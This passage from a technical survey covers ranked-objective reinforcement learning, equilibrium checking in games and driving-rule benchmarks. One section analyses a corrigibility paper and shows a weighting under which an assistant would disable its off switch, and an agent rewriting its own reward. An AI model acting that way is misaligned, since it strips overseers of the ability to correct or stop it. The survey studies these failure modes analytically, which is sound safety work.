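*LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises earlier methods because designers must repeatedly tune their thresholds to match the scale of the rewards. It instead projects each update onto directions compatible with the more important levels. *LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety above reward in offline learning, where the agent learns from recorded data. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) ranks avoiding norm violations, as estimated by learned values, above the task reward. A second version adds a level for reaching a goal state, so an agent that can reach the goal looks for the most compliant path there.

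These guarantees don't carry over directly when several agents learn at once. The convergence proof for the filter assumes that an action always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state, but these probabilities change as the other agents learn. The agents may also have no equilibrium to converge to, as in matching pennies with a second aim. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) studies agents with several rewards each, but it weights the rewards instead of ranking them.

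Ties are a problem for groups of learners even without a ranking. In *Kant-Q* (2026), agents in a symmetric game learn the best strategy for all of them to share. If two actions tie exactly, the agents' estimates of their values can keep swapping order forever, and different agents may favour different actions. A tolerance for small differences would help, but agents could still disagree about an action whose value is near the edge of that tolerance.

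### Turning ranked temporal goals into one reward

A goal such as "return to the station again and again" has no obvious reward. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) converts a ranked list of such goals into a single reward for ordinary Q-learning.

1. An automaton tracks each goal, with a Büchi condition on certain transitions, called accepting.
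2. One bit per goal records whether its automaton has made an accepting transition since the last reset.
3. When at least one bit is set, the agent may "cash in", which resets all the bits. With probability 1 − ζ, the run ends and pays the total weight of the goals whose bits were set. With probability ζ, the run continues and pays nothing.

An agent that keeps meeting a goal has repeated chances to collect the goal's weight, so it eventually does so with probability 1. If ζ is close to 1, an agent that makes only a few accepting transitions rarely collects anything.

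It does sometimes receive a reward, however, so the rewards overstate the probability of meeting a goal by up to some error ε. If the levels were compared strictly in order, this error at level 1 would outweigh any real difference at level 2. Hahn and colleagues therefore use weights, with each level's weight at least 1 + 1/p times the next. Here p is the smallest non-zero difference between two positional strategies in their probability of meeting a goal. Finite weights are enough because there are finitely many positional strategies.

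The drawback is that the parameters can become extreme. With three goals and p = 0.1, the weights are 121, 11 and 1. ε times their sum must stay below p, so ε must be below about 0.00075. The bound on ε is (1 − ζ) times the expected number of accepting transitions before the play settles down. If that number is 10, ζ must be above 0.9999. Q-learning also needs a discount factor even closer to 1. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) quotes a worst-case bound on how close. For ten states and transition probabilities of 0, ½ or 1, the bound requires a factor within 10⁻⁸⁰ of 1, which standard floating-point arithmetic can't distinguish from 1.

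Much less extreme values worked in the experiments. The default settings were a weight ratio of 10, ζ = 0.99 and a discount factor of 0.999. Hahn and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand for each task. In an unknown environment, a user doesn't know p and so can't tell whether the weights are large enough.

In one task, a robot on a 4 × 7 grid moves one or two cells at a time, each with probability ½ where there is room. Its aims are to keep visiting either of two pairs of marked cells, to avoid danger, and to reach a charger.

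| Ranking | Marked cells | No danger | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked cells, no danger, charger | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No danger, marked cells, charger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Marked cells first, the other two equal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row uses a 2023 extension that allows weights within a level. The robot accepts more danger in that row because the two lower probabilities add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

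The automata and bits also increase the number of states. The robot's 28 states become 3,584, and a model with 19 states and seven goals grows to more than five million states, though the program builds only those it visits. Every experiment finished in under four minutes, but one needed 700,000 training runs.

In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) use long-run average rewards instead of discounted ones. Their method covers one class of temporal goals and converges if the agent can reach any state from any other.

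### Safety values above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies ranked rewards to an AI assistant that people should be able to correct or switch off. The assistant's five values, from most to least important, are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, but the assistant maximises a weighted sum with weights α₁ to α₅. Waiting scores 1 on the first value, and acting without approval or shutting itself down scores −1. Switching to waiting therefore gains 2α₁. It can cost at most 2α₃ for truthfulness, α₄ for side effects and 2Bα₅ for the task, where the task's value lies between −B and B. So one condition is

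2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅.

Under this and two similar conditions, Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the best strategy is always to wait, tell the truth, avoid side effects and then do the task as well as possible. Much of this is built into the scores, since the most important value directly rewards waiting.

The condition omits α₂, the weight for the off switch, because waiting never affects the switch in this model. In other settings, the weights may fail to enforce the ranking. For example, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions if B is 1 and the smallest possible penalty for side effects is 0.1. The weighted penalty is then 2 × 22 = 44 for a lie and 23 for disabling the switch, so an assistant forced to choose between them would disable the switch.

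A second theorem allows for errors in learning and planning, and shows that the probability of a safety failure is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 11. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes that the error is bounded in every possible history. A learned reward can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in rare situations.

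The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to exceed the most that later rounds could be worth. The margin for side effects is below α₄, while the four safety weights add up to more than 4α₄. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so the discount factor γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi instead states that, without clipping the rewards, suitable weights exist for discount factors up to 1/3 in the best case. At γ = 0.1, the bound for ten rounds also multiplies the error by more than a billion.

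Nayebi also proves that no single reward makes an agent correctable in every environment. One reason is that the agent may be able to rewrite its reward to a constant more than twice as high as anything it could otherwise earn. The same argument applies to the weighted sum, which avoids the problem only because the theorems assume that rewards are bounded and that the assistant can't rewrite them.

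Obedience doesn't ensure good results either, since a careless person may approve harmful actions. In the one-round game, Nayebi proves that the expected benefit is not negative if the person always switches the assistant off when acting would be worse than stopping, and if stopping is not harmful on average. Measuring honesty and side effects over tasks lasting several hours is still an open problem, and so is setting the weights automatically.

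If an attacker may have modified the assistant, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will ever break the safety rules. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because one could build an agent that misbehaves exactly when a given program halts. Nayebi states that for a limited number of steps, a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is zero. As stated, this would also give fast randomised algorithms for NP-complete problems, because an agent could guess a solution at random and misbehave only if the guess is correct. Sampling can find common violations quickly but may miss rare ones.

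## Checking that a system acts on its stated preferences

Engineers who have computed or learned a strategy still have to check it. Ordinary verification tests whether a property holds whatever the surroundings do, and few vehicles would pass because another driver could always choose to ram them. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) notes that many systems now combine control code with autonomous robots and human users, and argues for judging them on the assumption that these agents pursue their own aims. Rational verification therefore considers only the equilibria of the game.

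### A check from start to finish

An automated car is waiting in a side road as a taxi approaches on the main road, with a van close behind. The car can pull out or let both pass. If it pulls out, the taxi can brake or keep going, and if the taxi brakes, the van can brake or keep going. Each of the three has two ranked aims: to avoid a crash (level 1) and to avoid delay (level 2).

The graph has seven vertices, one for each decision and one for each of the four ways the encounter can end. The table lists crashes and seconds of delay.

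| Course of events | Car | Taxi | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car waits | (0, 8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Car pulls out, taxi and van brake | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Car pulls out, taxi brakes, van hits taxi | (0, 0) | (1, 23) | (1, 20) |
| Car pulls out, taxi hits car | (1, 20) | (1, 20) | (0, 20) |

To compare two plays by the taxi's preferences, an automaton only has to record whether and how each has ended. Each play has either reached one of four endings or not finished yet, so 5 × 5 = 25 states are enough.

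Suppose the engineers have programmed the car to pull out. Deleting the edge for waiting leaves a game between the taxi and the van, with four pairs of strategies:

- The taxi brakes and the van brakes. This is an equilibrium, because either driver would cause a crash by keeping going.
- The taxi brakes and the van keeps going. The van would gain by braking.
- The taxi keeps going, and the van would have braked. The taxi would gain by braking.
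- The taxi keeps going, and the van would not have braked. This is an equilibrium. The taxi crashes either way and loses three more seconds if it brakes first, while the van never gets to choose.

So "no crash" holds in some equilibria but not all. A verification program would return the last pair as a counterexample, including the van's plan, which is needed to make sense of the crash.

The engineers can reject the counterexample because the van's plan is an empty threat. A van behind a braking taxi would brake, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium is the one in which both brake. They may also decide that the model scores crashes too coarsely. If level 1 measured the energy of the impact, and a bump from behind were milder than hitting the car, the taxi would brake whatever the van did, and the crash would no longer be an equilibrium. Or they can program the car to wait, which adds eight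 seconds and rules out a crash in this model.

The result also depends on fixing the car's strategy. If the car is a player too, no Nash equilibrium contains a crash, because a car that expected the taxi to keep going would wait. But the car still pulls out in one of those equilibria. If engineers found no crash in the three-player game and then programmed the car to pull out, it could still crash.

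### Four questions and their costs

The table gives the computational complexity of each question in the example under Nash equilibrium. It covers turn-based games in which an automaton describes each player's preferences by comparing two plays.

| Question | Input besides graph and preferences | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do these strategies form an equilibrium? | a finite machine for every player | PSPACE-complete |
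| Can this play be the outcome of an equilibrium? | a lasso | equivalent to solving parity games |
| Does this system meet its specification in some, or in all, equilibria of the others? | a finite machine for the system, a specification | PSPACE-complete |
| Can anyone build a system that meets the specification in some equilibrium? | a specification | PSPACE-complete |
| Can anyone build a system that meets it in all equilibria? | a specification | undecidable |

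Checking a full set of strategies is harder than checking a play because small machines can produce a very long play. Ten machines with four memory states each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint states, and the play may pass through all of them before it repeats. When the play is instead given as a lasso, its length counts towards the input size.

Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin check strategies by searching for a player who could alone bring about a play they would prefer. Their algorithm builds the agreed play and the alternative together, one step at a time, and stores only the current joint state and a few counters. To prove the problem PSPACE-hard, they let each player's memory represent one cell of a computer's tape. One extra player decides whether to start the computation and gains only if it accepts. If the number of players is fixed, the joint machine has polynomial size and the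 check takes polynomial time.

For a fixed system, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues combine the graph with the system's machine and keep only the moves the machine makes, as in the junction example. The other players' equilibria are then exactly their possible replies to the system. The algorithm uses the automaton for equilibrium outcomes to search for a reply that violates the specification. Checking the system is PSPACE-hard even with only one other player.

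A design may also leave some choices open. Brice adds a player called Demon, who makes these choices and always gets a payoff of 0. Demon never gains by changing strategy, so the check covers every way of completing the design. For preferences given by comparing automata, checking that every completion passes in all equilibria is still PSPACE-complete, but checking that every completion passes in at least one equilibrium is undecidable.

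The computational complexity of checking depends on how the preferences are given. If each player has a single parity or mean-payoff aim, Brice shows that checking a fixed system against all equilibria is co-NP-complete. For players who rank a temporal formula above a mean payoff, Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues show how to decide in doubly exponential time whether a property holds in some or all strict ε-equilibria. In continuous games, the nearest counterpart to these checks is the second-derivative test for a local equilibrium.

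### Building a system instead of checking one

In rational synthesis, a leader commits to a strategy, and the other players, the followers, respond with an equilibrium among themselves. In the cooperative version, the leader needs only one equilibrium that is good for it, because it can count on the followers to choose that one. In the non-cooperative version, every equilibrium has to be good for the leader.

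Suppose the automated car must avoid both crashes and delay. Pulling out solves the cooperative problem, because there is an equilibrium in which the taxi and the van brake. The non-cooperative problem has no solution, because pulling out can lead to the crash and waiting delays the car by eight seconds. The cooperative version suits a fleet whose operator can tell all the vehicles which equilibrium to follow, but a car among vehicles it can't coordinate with needs the non-cooperative version.

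Cooperative synthesis is no harder than finding an equilibrium. The algorithm looks for a play that the leader likes and that no follower can gain by deviating from, and it lets the leader help punish deviations. It doesn't need to check whether the leader would gain by deviating, because the leader has committed to its strategy.

Whether non-cooperative synthesis is decidable depends on how the players' preferences are specified. If each player has one goal in linear temporal logic, the problem is decidable in doubly exponential time. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues prove that it is undecidable, even with one leader and one follower, when preferences are given by automata that compare plays.

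The difference comes from how an equilibrium is recognised. A leader's strategy is like an infinite tree, with a branch for each way the followers might play. With ordinary goals, each branch either meets a follower's goal or misses it, regardless of the other branches. An automaton can therefore read the tree from the top and track which followers could still win at each point. When a comparing automaton defines the preferences, a follower's judgement of one branch depends on what the leader has planned on another, which may be far away in the tree. The follower's preferences can then force the leader to produce matching sequences on infinitely many branches.

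The proof uses this to encode the infinite Post correspondence problem, in which each letter of an alphabet has a left and a right translation, and the task is to find an infinite sequence of letters whose two translations are identical. For example, suppose the letter a becomes 01 on the left and 0 on the right, while b becomes 01 on the left and 10 on the right. Then abbb… is a solution, because both translations are 010101…. No algorithm can decide in general whether a solution exists.

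The game works as follows.

1. The leader names a letter.
2. The follower either lets the leader name another letter or stops the sequence by choosing "left" or "right".
3. After a stop, the play spells out the chosen translation of the last letter. The leader then adds symbols for ever, which should be the translation of the letters that would have come next.

Let Lᵢ be the play in which the follower stops at letter i and chooses left, and let Rᵢ be the same for right. The follower's preferences can form an endless chain, from worse to better:

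… L₃, L₂, L₁, R₁, R₂, R₃, …

Never stopping is worse than L₁. Each link of the chain holds only if the texts of the two neighbouring plays match. An automaton can check this with a small buffer, because one text lags behind the other by only a few symbols.

No play can meet the leader's specification, so the leader succeeds only if the follower has no equilibrium reply. If the leader has a solution to the correspondence problem and translates it correctly, the chain is unbroken and every play has a better one. Otherwise the chain breaks somewhere, and the play just below the break is an equilibrium. The leader therefore succeeds exactly when the correspondence problem has a solution. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues show that the synthesis problem is harder still, so there isn't even a procedure that eventually confirms every solvable case.

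The problem should remain decidable when players rank yes-or-no aims. Such aims divide plays into finitely many classes, so "no follower can reach a better class" is a finite combination of conditions on single plays. Strategy Logic, a formal language for statements about strategies, can express such combinations, and algorithms exist for checking its statements on a graph. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues name this kind of preference as a natural candidate for decidability. The undecidability proof also depends on counting a game without equilibria as a success for the leader, so it doesn't cover a version in which the leader must leave the followers at least one equilibrium.

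Even for the full class of preferences, engineers can limit the controller's memory to, say, ten states. A program can then check every possible controller, because there are finitely many. If none passes, the engineers know that no controller within their hardware's memory limit will work, though a larger one might.

### Replies without empty threats

If the followers' replies must be subgame perfect, pulling out meets the car's full specification in every equilibrium. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for players with one parity aim each. As in the older algorithm for finding Nash equilibria, two provers face a challenger, and the first prover can't see the dispute between the challenger and the second prover. Here the first prover reveals the system's strategy,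 the challenger chooses the other players' reply, and the second prover tries to show that the reply isn't subgame perfect or that it meets the system's aim.

The running time is doubly exponential in the number of players. If the number of players is fixed, the running time is exponential, or polynomial for reachability aims. The cooperative version is NP-complete for parity aims.

Checking a subgame perfect equilibrium can be easier than checking a Nash equilibrium. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) finds that, in games with chance that end after a fixed number of steps, the first problem is in PSPACE, while the second is EXPTIME-hard. A single point where some player could do better refutes subgame perfection, so a program can examine the points separately. For a Nash equilibrium, an improvement counts only if it raises the player's result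 from the start of the game.

The drawback of checking all subgame perfect equilibria is that a game with none, such as the exit-or-pass game, passes every such check. Brice gives an example in which the leader has no moves and always receives 0, yet passes a check that the leader's payoff is above 1. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos, because a leader can succeed by making a rational reply impossible.

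The remedy is to test the system against replies that are as rational as the game allows. In an ε-subgame perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy after any history. The check finds the smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists and examines all the equilibria for that ε. In Brice's example, the smallest ε is 1, and the leader fails the check, as it should. For mean-payoff games, a smallest ε always exists, and a program can find it with a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems. With ranked aims, the designer would also have to decide at which level of the ranking to allow gains of up to ε.

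### Software

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), which performs rational verification for Nash equilibria. The user writes each player as a module with Boolean variables, rules for changing them, and one goal in linear temporal logic. EVE decides whether an equilibrium exists and whether a further formula holds in some or all equilibria. It can also produce the equilibrium strategies. It goes through every set of players who might achieve their goals and looks for a play on which those players succeed and the others can't profitably deviate.

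One test models servers that alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates. Each server's goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium some server also serves clients infinitely often, although this is no server's goal. The table shows the running times, with a limit of two hours.

| Servers | States | Edges | Does an equilibrium exist? | Property in some equilibrium | Property in all equilibria |
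|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.4 s | 3.5 s | 1.4 s |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 17 s | 634 s | 336 s |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203 s | timed out | timed out |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 s | timed out | timed out |

On this model, two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, timed out on the property questions with five servers. EVE can handle a few hundred states, which is enough to model a junction but not a town. In another test, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid and must never share a cell. On grids of up to 10 × 10 cells, the experiment measured how long EVE took to decide whether an equilibrium exists and whether some equilibrium avoids a collision, though a safety engineer would want to know whether all of them do.

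The tools can also give different answers for the same game. In a three-player game with five states, EVE found an equilibrium, but PRALINE and MCMAS found none. EVE lets strategies depend on the actions players have taken, whereas the other two let them depend only on the states the game has visited. Anyone modelling traffic therefore has to decide whether each driver can see the other drivers' actions or only the resulting states.

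EVE doesn't accept ranked aims, but a user can split a ranked game into questions it does accept. Suppose three players have two ranked aims each, so that a play gives each player a result of 11, 10, 01 or 00. The user takes one of the 4³ = 64 combinations, such as (10, 11, 01), and gives each player the single goal of getting a better result than the one listed. EVE then looks for an equilibrium in which every player gets exactly the listed result. Nobody achieves their goal on such a play, so it is an equilibrium exactly when nobody can improve their result, which is also the condition in the ranked game. To test "no crash", the user searches each of the 64 combinations for an equilibrium that also contains a crash.

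Unlike EVE, PRISM-games accepts models with chance. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), it handles turn-based and simultaneous games, builds the whole game from modules with finite-valued variables, and can export the strategies it finds. For more than two players, it searches for equilibria by trying sets of actions that players might choose among at random, using two general-purpose solvers. Chatterjee and colleagues first described the extension of PRISM-games to ranked aims in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020). The extension handles far larger models than EVE, but it computes only what one player can guarantee against an opponent, not equilibria.

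### Testing vehicles against ranked rules

A complete driving system is usually too large for these tools, so engineers test it in simulation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark with 19 driving rules, organised in partially ordered rulebooks. Its traffic situations are short programs in the language Scenic. Each program gives ranges for quantities such as speeds and safety distances, and a simulator draws concrete cases from these ranges. Some situations are near-accidents reconstructed from collision reports with the help of a language model.

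Every rule has a score for how badly a vehicle has broken it, and the choice of formula can change which of two vehicles scores worse. For keeping a distance from other vehicles, the default score is the largest shortfall during the drive, and an alternative adds up the shortfalls at every time step. If one car comes one metre too close for a single step and another is 0.3 metres too close for ten steps, the first is worse by the default score (1 against 0.3) and the second is worse by the alternative (3 against 1).

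Chang and colleagues summarise a drive with an error value, the total weight of the rules it breaks. A rule with m rules ranked below it has weight 2ᵐ. In their example, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a car that breaks the collision rule and one clearance rule has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9. Each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined, so ranking drives by error value is consistent with the rulebook as long as it matters only whether a rule is broken, not how badly.

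When the degree of violation also matters, the error value can contradict the rulebook. Suppose one car touches another vehicle at walking pace and passes a third too closely, while a second car crashes at full speed but otherwise keeps its distance. Under the rulebook, the first car does better because its collision is gentler, but its error value is 9 and the second car's is 8. The weights also rank rules that the designer left unranked. If one of two unranked rules has three minor rules below it and the other has none, the first gets a weight of 8 and the second a weight of 1.

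Chang and colleagues report that their rules and rulebooks agree well with human choices between trajectories in a public dataset, and that the benchmark exposed failures in existing driving agents. Such tests can find violations but can't prove that there are none. The other road users follow programmed behaviours, so the results don't show how the car would fare among drivers who adapt to it.

### What a passed check leaves open

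**The model may be wrong.** The check of the waiting car assumes that the taxi drives straight. If the taxi can turn into the side road, a car waiting too close to the corner may be in its way. The real controller must also behave like the machine the engineers checked, which is hard to establish for a learned driving policy.

An equilibrium check can miss a danger if the model includes moves that aren't possible in reality. Suppose the modeller adds a grass verge onto which the taxi can swerve without a crash. The taxi then never accepts a collision, so pulling out passes the check, even if the real road has no verge and pulling out is dangerous. Extra moves don't cause this problem in a check against an opponent, because a strategy that withstands more moves also withstands fewer. For equilibria, engineers need to compare the model's moves with recorded traffic and repeat the check without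 the doubtful ones.

The other players may rank their aims differently. Suppose the van carries a loose load and its driver's top priority is keeping the load in place, which rules out hard braking. Then pulling out leads to a crash even under subgame perfect replies.

One reply is to leave doubtful pairs of aims unranked. Completing a ranking never adds equilibria, so a property that holds in all equilibria of the partially ranked game holds however the players complete their rankings. If the van's load and its safety are unranked, pulling out fails the check and waiting still passes. This approach raises more false alarms, because the check includes equilibria that no actual ranking would support.

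Another way to check is to infer the rankings from behaviour. If a driver chooses between known options, a simple procedure looks for an aim on which the chosen option was never worse than a rejected one, and puts that aim at level 1. It then sets aside the choices that this aim explains and repeats the search with the rest to fill the next level. If any strict ranking fits all the choices, the procedure finds one, because moving such an aim to the top can't make a ranking fit worse.

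Several rankings may fit the same behaviour equally well, and so may a weighted sum. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and they interpret this as ranking comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A planner using a weighted sum could have done the same if it gave a small weight to a short stretch in the wrong lane. In a game, behaviour also depends on what a driver expects others to do. In the model, the taxi driver ranks safety first but expects the van not to brake. An observer who saw the taxi drive into the car might wrongly conclude that the driver cares more about time than about safety.

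**The players may not reach the equilibrium that was checked.** If the taxi brakes because it expects the van to brake, while the van follows its plan from the other equilibrium, they collide. This pair of strategies isn't an equilibrium, so checking every equilibrium would not cover it.

The most robust response is to test the system against everything the other players can do, without assuming an equilibrium. Waiting passes this test in the model. When no useful strategy passes, engineers can exclude only the other players' plainly bad plans from the test. If the taxi brakes, the van behind it never does better by continuing than by braking, and sometimes does worse. If the taxi can rely on the van to brake, it should brake too, which makes pulling out safe. Each driver must trust the next one's judgement, but they don't have to coordinate on one of several equilibria. Vehicles that can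 communicate may instead agree on an equilibrium, as the ships did.

**The written ranking may not be what people want.** In heavy traffic, a car that waits for a clear road might never leave the side road, but it would still pass a check for "no crash". Engineers can catch this by also checking lower-ranked aims, such as whether the car eventually arrives. These checks don't help if the ranking itself is wrong, as it may be if it makes a car accept a harder collision to avoid being at fault.

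Comparing the ranking's results with human judgements, as Chang and colleagues do, can expose such mistakes, but only those that affect the cases compared. Most recorded drives involve no conflict between the top levels, so a ranking can match human judgements on nearly all of them and still be wrong about whom to protect in an unavoidable crash.
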